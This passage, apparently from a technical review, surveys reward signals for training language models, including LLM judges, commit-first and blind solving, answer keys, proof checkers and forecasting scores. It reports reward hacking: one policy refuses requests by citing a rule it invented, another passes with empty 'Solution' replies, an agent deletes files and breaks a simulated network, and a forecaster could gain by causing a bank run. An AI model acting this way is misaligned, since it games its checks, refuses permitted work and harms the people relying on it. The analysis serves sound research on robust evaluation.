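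With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used in training, while the gold-standard judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which looks like a success for reasoning.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy and found an exploit in all of them. The policy declined the request by citing a rule it had made up, and praised its own refusal. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

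The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%. It scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach this level, and Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model made the difference.

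Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set did little to predict how policies trained with a smaller judge would score on the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold-standard model's written reasoning scored 85.9 on agreement, and one trained without that reasoning scored 85.1. A policy trained with the first earned high gold-standard scores, but policies trained with the second did not. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed more closely than either, at 87.8, but its policies also failed to earn high scores. One explanation is that a judge which imitates the gold-standard model's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the smaller judge also works on the gold standard. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly. Their gold standard was a reference-free judge, so without manual inspection the exploit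 would have looked like progress. Zhou's exact-match audit doesn't have this weakness, but it needs questions with a known answer.

### Judges with a reference answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that giving a judge the correct answer often doesn't stop it from accepting bad responses, even though it then only has to compare. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was comparing the policy's responses with reference solutions, and the policy had stopped solving problems. Instead, it wrote responses of fewer than 30 tokens, usually a stock opening such as "Solution", and the judge accepted them.

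Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and openings like that one, on five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, the average share that each judge accepted was:

| Judge, with the reference answer in view | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% |
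| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% |

All of these models are at least a year old, and the more recent ones in the table did much better. An average of 0.7% can still matter in training, because a policy repeats whatever earns reward. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the worst of the ten responses 4.1% of the time. Larger size did not help within the Qwen family, where the 72-billion-parameter model accepted over five times as many responses as the 7-billion one.

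In the earlier definition $R = g(x,y,Z)$, the reference answer puts outside information into $Z$, but the scoring rule $g$ is still a language model, and its verdict may not depend on that information. When it doesn't, the policy can earn reward without predicting the reference answer. A fixed rule that compares strings can't be exploited this way, because a colon doesn't match any numerical answer. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially, perhaps because the judge then had little to do except compare the response with the reference. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of several verdicts were not reliable defences, and sometimes made the problem worse.

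Zhao and colleagues propose retraining the judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting 7- and 32-billion-parameter judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses, even though none had appeared in the added data. The 7-billion-parameter judge also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. This fixes the weakness the researchers knew about, but a policy in training would keep searching for others. Wang's policies got past their judges with fluent solutions that contained a real mistake.

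### Human judges

People have less time than a language model to check each answer, and they can be persuaded. In the ICLR 2025 paper that Zhou cites, Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They reported that the models became better at convincing human evaluators without becoming better at the tasks. Later work often cites the study as evidence that ordinary human-feedback training produces misleading models.

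Critics who re-ran the published code dispute that reading. In the story task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, although the model could take 4,096. In most cases the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could only reward arguments for sounding persuasive. In the critics' repeat runs, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

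The critics then repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model enough of the story. Reward and accuracy rose together. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy was a good deal lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original experiment. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. The critics didn't run a corrected version of the programming task, although they found that its length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

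The first author replied that truncation is common in training software, and that the story was deliberately hidden from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to read a long source. This defence is reasonable for the judge, since the reviewer who never opens the citations is in the same position. It is less convincing for the policy, because a system that answers questions about a document can normally read it. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and doubt only that this study measures how often ordinary training does so. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so the size of the effect on real people remains unknown.

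## Making the judge commit to its own answer first

After self-play, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 91% of its policy's wrong answers, although the same model could solve 93% of the problems on its own. Zhou blames *anchoring*, the tendency of a judge to go along with a candidate (the answer under review) after reading it. The proposed remedy is to have the judge produce its own answer and accept the candidate only if the two match.

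### Three ways to reach a verdict

In the earlier problem, Randy, Peter and Quincy draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and a policy adds these up to 31. A judge that scores the shown answer reads the question and the solution and rates how correct the solution looks. A judge that commits first also has the solution in its prompt, but must write a line such as "My answer: 41" before any comparison. Since 41 doesn't match 31, the judge rejects the solution, however convincing it looks. A judge that solves blind sees only the question, and its answer is compared with the policy's afterwards.

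Telling a judge to solve the problem is not enough. Zhou's two prompts both did so, but neither tied the verdict to the judge's own result. The standard prompt asked for a structured reply with the score as the first field, and the reply was cut off at 256 tokens. The stronger prompt told the judge to work out the solution before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

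Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had tried similar procedures on a small scale. GPT-4 compared two older models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to answer the question independently before grading, it made this error in 6. In many cases under this prompt, its own working repeated the candidates' mistake exactly. When it first answered without seeing the candidates, and then graded with that answer as a reference, it made the error in 3. Committing to an answer first therefore makes the judge's answer less likely to depend on the candidates, but doesn't rule this out as blind solving does.

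### The independence bound

Suppose a question has the correct answer $c$, the candidate is a wrong answer $a$, and the judge's own answer is $S$. The judge accepts only if $S = a$. Since $a$ is wrong, $S = a$ implies that $S$ is wrong too, so

$$\Pr[S = a] \le \Pr[S \ne c]$$

Averaging over all the wrong candidates gives a limit on the false-positive rate:

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the solver's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Independence matters because of how a developer measures $s$. If the judge answers without any influence from the candidate, its accuracy when working alone is the right figure to use. If the candidate influences the judge's answer, that figure no longer applies.

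The bound is usually loose, because the solver has to make the same mistake as the policy, and not just any mistake. Let $m$ be the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. Then

$$f = (1-s)\,m$$

With Zhou's solver, $1-s$ is 0.07 and the blind false-positive rate is about 0.012, so $m$ is about 0.17, meaning that roughly one in six solver errors coincided with the policy's.

Overall accuracy can overstate $s$, since the policy and the solver tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a solver gets 93 of 100 questions right, the policy gets 20 wrong, and all seven of the solver's errors fall among those 20. Then $s$ is 65% and the ceiling is 35%, not the 7% that overall accuracy would suggest. This hardly matters in Zhou's audit, because the policy got about 70% of the questions wrong. Even if every solver error fell among them, the ceiling would be about 10%.

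### Detecting dependence on the candidate

A judge that supposedly solves the problem itself and then compares answers can't be answering independently if its false-positive rate is above $1-s$. Zhou applies this test to the judge with the stronger prompt. Its false-positive rate was 0.719, which exceeds the ceiling of $1-s = 0.07$ by $\Delta = 0.649$.

The excess also gives a lower bound on how much the judge's answer reveals about the candidate. Seeing the candidate raises the probability that the judge gives the same answer by at least $\Delta$ on average. That increase can't exceed the total variation distance between the judge's answers with and without the candidate, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality says that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of this distance. Averaging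 over questions and candidates gives

$$I(S; A \mid Q) \ge 2\Delta^2 = 2 \times 0.649^2 \approx 0.84 \text{ nats}$$

or about 1.2 bits, where $A$ is the candidate and $Q$ the question. Zhou notes that this figure assumes the judge followed its instructions. A judge that never solved the problem, and simply scored the text, would show the same excess. Either way the verdict depended on the candidate.

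The test can detect copying but can't rule it out. A solver that is right half the time has a ceiling of 50%, so it could copy many wrong answers without exceeding it.

### Results on mathematics

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted its own policy's wrong answers under each procedure:

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Questions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Score the shown answer | 90.6% | 1,319 |
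| Score it after an instruction to solve the problem | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit first, candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solve blind | 1.0% | 1,319 |

On 128 questions, 1.2% is about one wrong answer. The commit-first judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time, and the blind solver accepted 97% of the policy's right answers. The method also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, whose discrimination, $t-f$, rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

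Zhou then used the blind verdict as the training reward. Over three seeds, the reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate at 1%. With the ordinary judge as the reward, the rate had reached 89%. In a second set of runs, with Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three seeds.

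Accuracy didn't rise in either case. Zhou audited only one Gemma run on the full test set, and its accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. Zhou concludes that a sound reward prevents inflation but doesn't create ability. However, the runs were short, with two rounds of 128 questions each, and even exact-match labels had raised accuracy by only three points, so the results don't rule out a gain from longer training.

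It is also unclear how much of the drop in false positives comes from the order of the steps. In the Gemma runs, the judge that saw the answer before scoring it had 256 tokens for its reply, while the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and extended reasoning switched on. Some of the drop may come from having enough room to solve the problem at all. A cleaner comparison would give both judges the same token budget.

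### Results on code

On code, the benefit depended on whether the judge could solve the problems. Zhou returned to the pool of programs by Qwen3-1.7B and had each judge commit to a solution before scoring. The judge–truth gap for the program selected from 16 was:

| Judge | Scoring the shown program | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (also the policy) | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reported | 0.308 |
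| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | Not reported | 0.225 |

The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to them made its selections slightly worse. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved, but its gap of 0.227 is still large. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so the exact-match rule behind the bound doesn't apply. In the main runs, the judge committed only to a sketch of an algorithm. Requiring a complete program instead produced nearly the same pattern.

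In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) saw the method both succeed and fail with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run over twelve rounds, and the two best from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. Gozel calls the method commit-first, but it is a form of blind solving because the judge solved each task before any scoring began.

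One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With ordinary judging, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. When the judge compared programs with its own solution, the number of these failures fell to zero in both runs. On the other affected task, parsing written durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own parser accepted malformed input and scored 0.667 on the hidden tests. One run ended with programs that got exactly the same test score, but the evaluator rated them 0.99.

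Gozel proposes checking in advance whether the judge can solve the tasks. This check cost pennies here. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the result. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so success there may have depended on happening to produce a correct solution at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it even under ordinary judging. These are small experiments, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

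Few developers seem to get this protection by default. Gozel examined the templates in eight evaluation frameworks and found 24 where it would make sense for the judge to commit to an answer first, but none included that step. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, using wording copied from a common source.

### Independence from the policy

The bound assumes that the solver's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, but it allows the solver and the policy to be the same model. This matters a great deal in training. The following argument is analysis rather than a published result.

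Suppose the solver is a frozen copy of the policy with the same freedom to reason, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that it answers question $x$ with $y$. The policy earns 1 when its answer matches the solver's, so the average reward for answering $y$ is

$$\bar r(x,y) = q(y \mid x)$$

Correctness doesn't appear in this expression. The reward is the agreement reward discussed earlier, with votes from a frozen copy, and it adds no information that the starting weights lacked.

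If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, training favours that answer. The bound still holds, because the false-positive rate and the solver's error rate on this question are both 70%.

Training can also raise the ceiling, because $s$ covers only the questions that the policy gets wrong. Suppose a solver always gives the same answer to a given question and gets 93 of 100 questions right. A policy that learns to copy it perfectly is wrong on the other seven, and the solver accepts all seven wrong answers. The false-positive rate is then 100%, which is within the bound because $s$ is zero on those questions.

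The policy cannot change the solver's overall error rate. Every accepted wrong answer requires a solver error, so the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted never exceeds that rate. In this example, the judge–truth gap can't exceed seven percentage points, however long training continues. This guarantee is valuable when the solver is frozen and accurate. But a solver that is wrong half the time allows a gap of up to 50 points, and if training updates the solver too, its error rate can rise.

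Zhou's main experiment doesn't test the case in which the policy and solver have the same abilities. With its reasoning switched off, the policy got about 20% of the questions right, against the solver's 93%. The policy had the skill in its weights but couldn't use it in the required answer format. The solver was therefore close to an answer key, and the policy couldn't predict the solver's mistakes without doing computation that the format prevented. In ordinary training, the policy would reason in full and would fail largely the same questions as its copy.

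The solver in the Gemma runs had different weights from the policy, but the imbalance in skill was the same, with the policy starting at 24% accuracy and the solver at 93%. The code experiment comes closer to testing missing skill, because Qwen3-1.7B wrote the programs with full reasoning. Committing first made its judgments of those programs worse. A direct test would train a policy that reasons in full on problems it often fails, once with a copy of itself as the blind solver and once with an equally accurate model from another family.

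### Errors that different models share

A solver from another developer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the policy's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions when both were wrong, which is the quantity $m$. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

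Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

If a solver is right on 80% of the questions that the policy gets wrong and $m$ is 60%, the false-positive rate is 12%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem because they offer few wrong options, and Zhou's arithmetic problems gave a much lower $m$. However, $m$ may rise during training, because a wrong answer earns reward only when it matches the solver's, which pushes the policy toward the solver's particular mistakes.

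### What a matching rule gives up

A judge that accepts only its own answer can't reward a correct answer that it failed to find. Kim and colleagues graded models by whether they matched a judge model's answers, which is in effect the same as having the judge solve each problem blind. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. In training, the judge's accuracy therefore limits how much reward a correct policy can get, and a policy that becomes more accurate than the judge gets less reward for answering correctly than for copying the judge's answers.

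Making the judge answer first gives up the advantage of checking a solution over generating one. GPT-4o could improve a policy that already outscored it on the integration exam because it judged solutions it could not have produced. If solutions had been required to match its own answers, correct solutions to the problems it failed would have received no reward. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a visual puzzle on which twelve attempts agreed on one wrong output, eight agreed on another, and only one attempt was right. Judges that read the full reasoning picked the right one. However, those judges were choosing among finished attempts, and a policy trained against them could learn to write reasoning that persuades them.

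The solver's own answer can also make its judgments worse when that answer is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had models choose the correct response from pairs of answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions, with different references in view. They measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's results were:

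| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The judge's own answer helped greatly when it was correct. When it was wrong, agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though both figures are highly uncertain. A correct reference restored agreement. Krumdick and colleagues found that model-written references that people had checked worked about as well as human-written ones.

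A developer could instead withhold the label when the solver seems unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge for factual questions that searches the web when its confidence is low and abstains if it is still unsure. Searching adds information that the solver's weights lack, and abstaining removes a training example, but neither helps when the solver is confidently wrong.

### Answers that cannot be matched exactly

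Exact matching works for integers but can fail even on short factual answers. If the solver writes "July 1969" and the policy writes "1969", a strict comparison rejects an answer that may be correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that comparisons with references can miss correct answers that are less specific or that give only some of the answers to a question with several.

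Using a language model for the comparison allows for such variation, but it also lets the policy's text influence the verdict again. The empty responses fooled judges in this way even when a reference answer was in view. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges also often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they believe. This matters most when one model solves the problem and another compares the answers. Extracting a short final answer from each response and comparing only those would give the policy less text with which to influence the verdict.

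For essays, advice or research summaries, there may be no single answer to commit to. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric or to executable tests but leaves both to future work, and Gozel excludes subjective tasks. In related work by Zeng and colleagues (2024), cited by Krumdick and colleagues, judges that wrote their own reference responses became better overall at assessing whether a response followed its instructions. That work did not test what happens when a policy trains against such judgments.

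A judge could write its criteria from the prompt alone and then check the response against each one. This would stop a persuasive response from shaping the criteria, but the bound wouldn't apply. Its proof relies on a wrong candidate matching the judge's answer only when the judge is also wrong. With a list of criteria, a flawed response can meet every item even if the whole list is correct. For example, if the judge checks only that a research summary states the main finding, the sample size and the limitations, a summary that does so but invents its citations still passes.

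## Labels that depend on information from outside the model

A judge that has the cited papers can reject a research summary with invented citations, even if the summary meets every item on a checklist. The papers are outside information, the $Z$ in the earlier definition $R = g(x,y,Z)$. Developers also get outside information from answer keys, test runs, instruments and later events. A wrong response can still earn reward if the scoring rule ignores $Z$, as when language models that had been given the correct answer accepted a response consisting of a single punctuation mark. It can also earn reward if $Z$ is too weakly related to whether the response is right.

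### Answer keys, test runs and proofs

An answer key records work that someone did before training, and a string comparison between the policy's answer and the key produces a label that depends on that work. But a policy can gain reward from errors in the key. If 2% of the entries are wrong, a policy that always answers correctly gets 98% of the available reward. It can get the rest only by reproducing the errors, which it could learn to do if they follow a pattern or if it is scored against the same hidden answers many times.

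Longer answers seldom match word for word. Alibaba's Qwen Team had this problem in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to imitate computer environments. The model reads the history of, say, a terminal session and the next command, and predicts what the terminal will print. In one version of the reward, a judge saw the real output and chose which prediction was closer to it, the policy's or the starting checkpoint's. Training converged slowly. Each comparison yielded only a 0 or a 1, and the judge's choices were unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently.

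Running a program adds a computation that the policy did not do. Like counting the primes below ten million, it provides usable information rather than Shannon information, because the code and the tests already determine the result. But a test suite covers only some inputs, so a sorting function that loses duplicate entries passes if none of the test lists contain duplicates. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect patch. That figure doesn't measure how often a policy in training would find these gaps in the tests.

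A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of untested inputs because it verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement unless the checker has a bug or the policy can add axioms. But the formal statement may differ from what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3$ equals 0, and a translator who forgets this can turn a hard theorem into an easy or a false one. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the policy can earn full reward by proving the contradiction.

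### Documents that the solver cannot see

Open-ended tasks often can't be graded with an answer key or by running a program. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema et al., 2026) uses documents as the outside information instead. It starts with three copies of one language model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The judge, which stays frozen, reads the same article and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The Solver sees only the task and has to search a collection of documents for what it needs. The judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the share of criteria met becomes the main part of the Solver's reward.

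Because the judge is a copy of the starting model, anything new in the label has to come from the documents. Kwan and colleagues give two conditions for this to happen. The task must need the document, so that the Solver can't answer from its weights alone, and the rubric must contain information from the document that the task doesn't reveal. With $d$ for the document, $q$ for the task and $\mathcal{G}$ for the rubric, they write the conditions as

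$$I(q; d) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\mathcal{G}; d \mid q) > 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before. Suppose the article describes the collapse of a particular bridge. A request for an essay on why bridges collapse fails the first condition in spirit, because a model can write that essay from general knowledge. A request to explain what the official inquiry recommended needs the article. If the rubric then asks only for a clear structure and a balanced tone, it fails the second condition. If it asks for the date of the report, the cost of the repairs and the name of the contractor, the Solver has to find them.

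The formulas require less than the verbal descriptions do, because neither formula refers to the Solver's knowledge or to the quality of the answer. A task satisfies the first if it gives any clue to its source document, so a question about the capital of France, drawn from an article on France, passes even though any language model can answer it. A rubric can satisfy the second by demanding a trivial detail that no good answer would mention.

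The training loop therefore needs further safeguards. The judge rejects tasks that stray from the document or that name things too vaguely for the Solver to find. The Challenger earns most when the Solver meets about half the criteria, which keeps the tasks neither trivial nor hopeless. Long answers lose part of their reward. Kwan and colleagues removed some of these features in runs with Qwen3-8B:

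| Version | Average on eight open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| SCOPE, three rounds | 43.1 |
| Challenger frozen after the first round | 40.5 |
| Without the checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts | 41.5 |

Without the checks, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the document but still produced middling scores. The judge tended to score longer answers higher even with a hidden rubric, so without the length penalty the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, and training eventually collapsed.

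Kwan and colleagues made another comparison relevant to the second condition, separately varying the size of the model that wrote the rubrics and the size of the model that graded answers against them. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the benchmark average by 2.8 points. Increasing the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points. The smaller rubric writer often left out facts specific to the document, so any answer on the right topic could satisfy its rubrics.

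Language models also graded the open-ended benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect features that such graders score highly. Short factual questions are a firmer test because they have known answers, although a language model also compared the responses with those answers. Qwen3-8B's average on seven sets of these questions rose from 54.0 to 61.8. Wikipedia's content is also hard to hide from a Solver, since language models usually train on it and the Solver may recall an article it has not retrieved.

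### Physical measurements

A label can come from an instrument reading, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir et al., 2026) describes a small training loop that uses one such reading, the amount of storage a program frees. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explored a simulated computer network and wrote code to gain space on it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model only on behaviour that led to a net gain. In the version that trained on all its past data, the average gain per run rose from 3.7 to 17.0 gigabytes after the first round, then fluctuated between 18.6 and 28.7 gigabytes over the next eleven rounds.

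Dodgson and colleagues claim that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, because only real consequences count. The policy can't gain storage by writing persuasive text, but a script that deletes someone's only backup frees as much space as one that deletes temporary files of the same size. Some runs left the simulated network unusable, and the researchers deliberately watched how long the model would take to unlearn its reluctance to run potentially destructive code. The label is perfect if the developer wants only storage, but a developer who wanted a tidy, working computer would call the same behaviour reward hacking.

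Instruments add another weakness when the policy can act on them, as with the vault camera in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A robot rewarded for a low thermometer reading could move the thermometer to the window instead of cooling the room. Limiting the policy to proposing things for others to measure removes most of this opportunity, but not all. In a chemical screen that detects activity by fluorescence, a policy could still learn to propose molecules that fluoresce by themselves.

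### Events that happen after the answer

Nobody can look up an event that has not happened yet, which makes later events attractive as labels. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the idea to a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model reads a question about a future event and states a probability $\hat p$. Once the outcome $z$ is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it receives the negative *Brier score*:

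$$r = -(\hat p - z)^2$$

Let $q$ be the probability of the event given everything that the policy knows. The average reward for reporting $\hat p$ is

$$-q(1-\hat p)^2 - (1-q)\,\hat p^{\,2} = -(\hat p - q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

Only the term $-(\hat p - q)^2$ depends on the report, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\hat p = q$. The policy therefore does best by reporting its true probability. For a 70% chance of rain, the rewards are:

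| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. Many natural alternatives lack it. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an average penalty of only 0.30, so training would teach the policy to exaggerate its confidence.

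The honest forecast still loses 0.21 because evidence is missing. Suppose a pressure reading could sort these days into two groups, with two thirds of the days having a 95% chance of rain and the rest a 20% chance. A policy that looked up the reading and reported the matching probability would lose only 0.085 on average. *AlphaBet* (2026) likewise separates two ways to improve, finding relevant information and turning it into accurate probabilities. For any strictly proper score, raising the expected reward brings forecasts closer to the true probabilities on average.

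In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events using only text from before each event, and rewarded its forecasts with proper scores based on the outcomes. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error (the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happened) halved. It also forecast better than a Qwen3 model seven times its size.

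*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the policy search for evidence during training, with filters that blocked anything published after a question's cutoff date. On more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and the policy learned to cut its searches per answer from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues also report that it beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, with a Brier loss of 0.254 against 0.256, but that difference is too small to mean much. If their variant of the score uses the same scale as above, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both models.

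Forecasting rewards are noisy because each question has only one outcome. If it rains, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than one of 70%, even if the true chance was 70%. Over many questions the dry days correct this, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the correction. In a group of only two forecasts, 70% and 90%, the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1. If the true chance is 70%, the 90% forecast gets +1 on the 70% of days when it rains and −1 on the others, an average of +0.4, so training favours the worse forecast. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.02 and training favours the 70% forecast. The same bias appears in larger groups whose forecasts lie close together. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) is among the papers that use a version of GRPO without the division, though for other tasks.

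This calculation is an illustration, not a published finding about these forecasting models, but it fits two warnings in the literature. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that scores with the same ideal forecast can give different learning signals when a group-relative method trains on finite samples. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and treats such forecasts as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Its suggested remedies include stopping training early. Memorised outcomes would also push forecasts towards these extremes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach the model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

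Delay is the other main problem. *FutureWorld* (2026) has a policy forecast events that are still open and trains it as the outcomes become known. Its experiment ran for eight consecutive days, so it could only use questions that resolved within days. A forecast about an election two years away would be rewarded long after the policy that made it had changed. Most researchers therefore train on events that have already happened and hide the later evidence from the policy. According to the survey, resolved questions may appear in the pretraining text, in which case the policy can recall the outcome instead of forecasting it.

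Prediction markets provide a quicker label. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats such prices as the best available approximation to the unknown true probability. Rewarding forecasts for being close to the price removes the wait and most of the noise, but if traders overrate favourites, the policy learns to overrate them too.

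The argument for honest forecasts also depends on the forecast not affecting the event. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm, and a widely trusted model announces a 99% chance. Customers withdraw their money, and the bank now has a 99% chance of failing. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, but the average Brier loss is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The policy would therefore score better by causing the bank run, because the run makes the outcome easier to predict. Training on past events avoids this, since nothing the policy writes can change them. With live questions, developers can keep the forecasts private until the events resolve.

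### Information that only the teacher sees

Some methods pass on more of the outside information than a single score can, by showing it to a second copy of the model. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student answers a question given only the question. A teacher with the same weights sees the question and a reference solution, and computes the probability of each possible next word at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

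Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the student can't fully match such a teacher. Write $Z$ for the reference solution, $X$ for the question, $Y_t$ for the next token and $Y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The training loss, an average KL divergence between teacher and student, splits into

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; Z \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The term $\mathcal{L}^*$ measures the student's distance from the teacher's average behaviour over all the reference solutions that might have accompanied the question. Training can reduce this term to zero. The mutual information measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the particular solution it was given, and changing the student's weights does not affect it.

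For example, suppose that a problem has two good methods and that the reference solution uses each half the time. Whichever method the reference uses, the teacher starts with it 90% of the time. The student doesn't know which reference the teacher has, so the best it can do is to start with each method half the time. The remaining loss is

$$1 - \left(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\right) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

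On average, this gap does no harm, because the pulls towards the two methods cancel. But each training example pulls towards one particular reference, and the student can follow that pull only by learning which reference goes with which question. In Yang and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the model referred more and more often to a reference solution it had never seen. In one answer, it wrote that its result contradicted the "reference solution" and then questioned its own calculation. Yang and colleagues attribute these changes to the accumulation of the pulls from individual examples.

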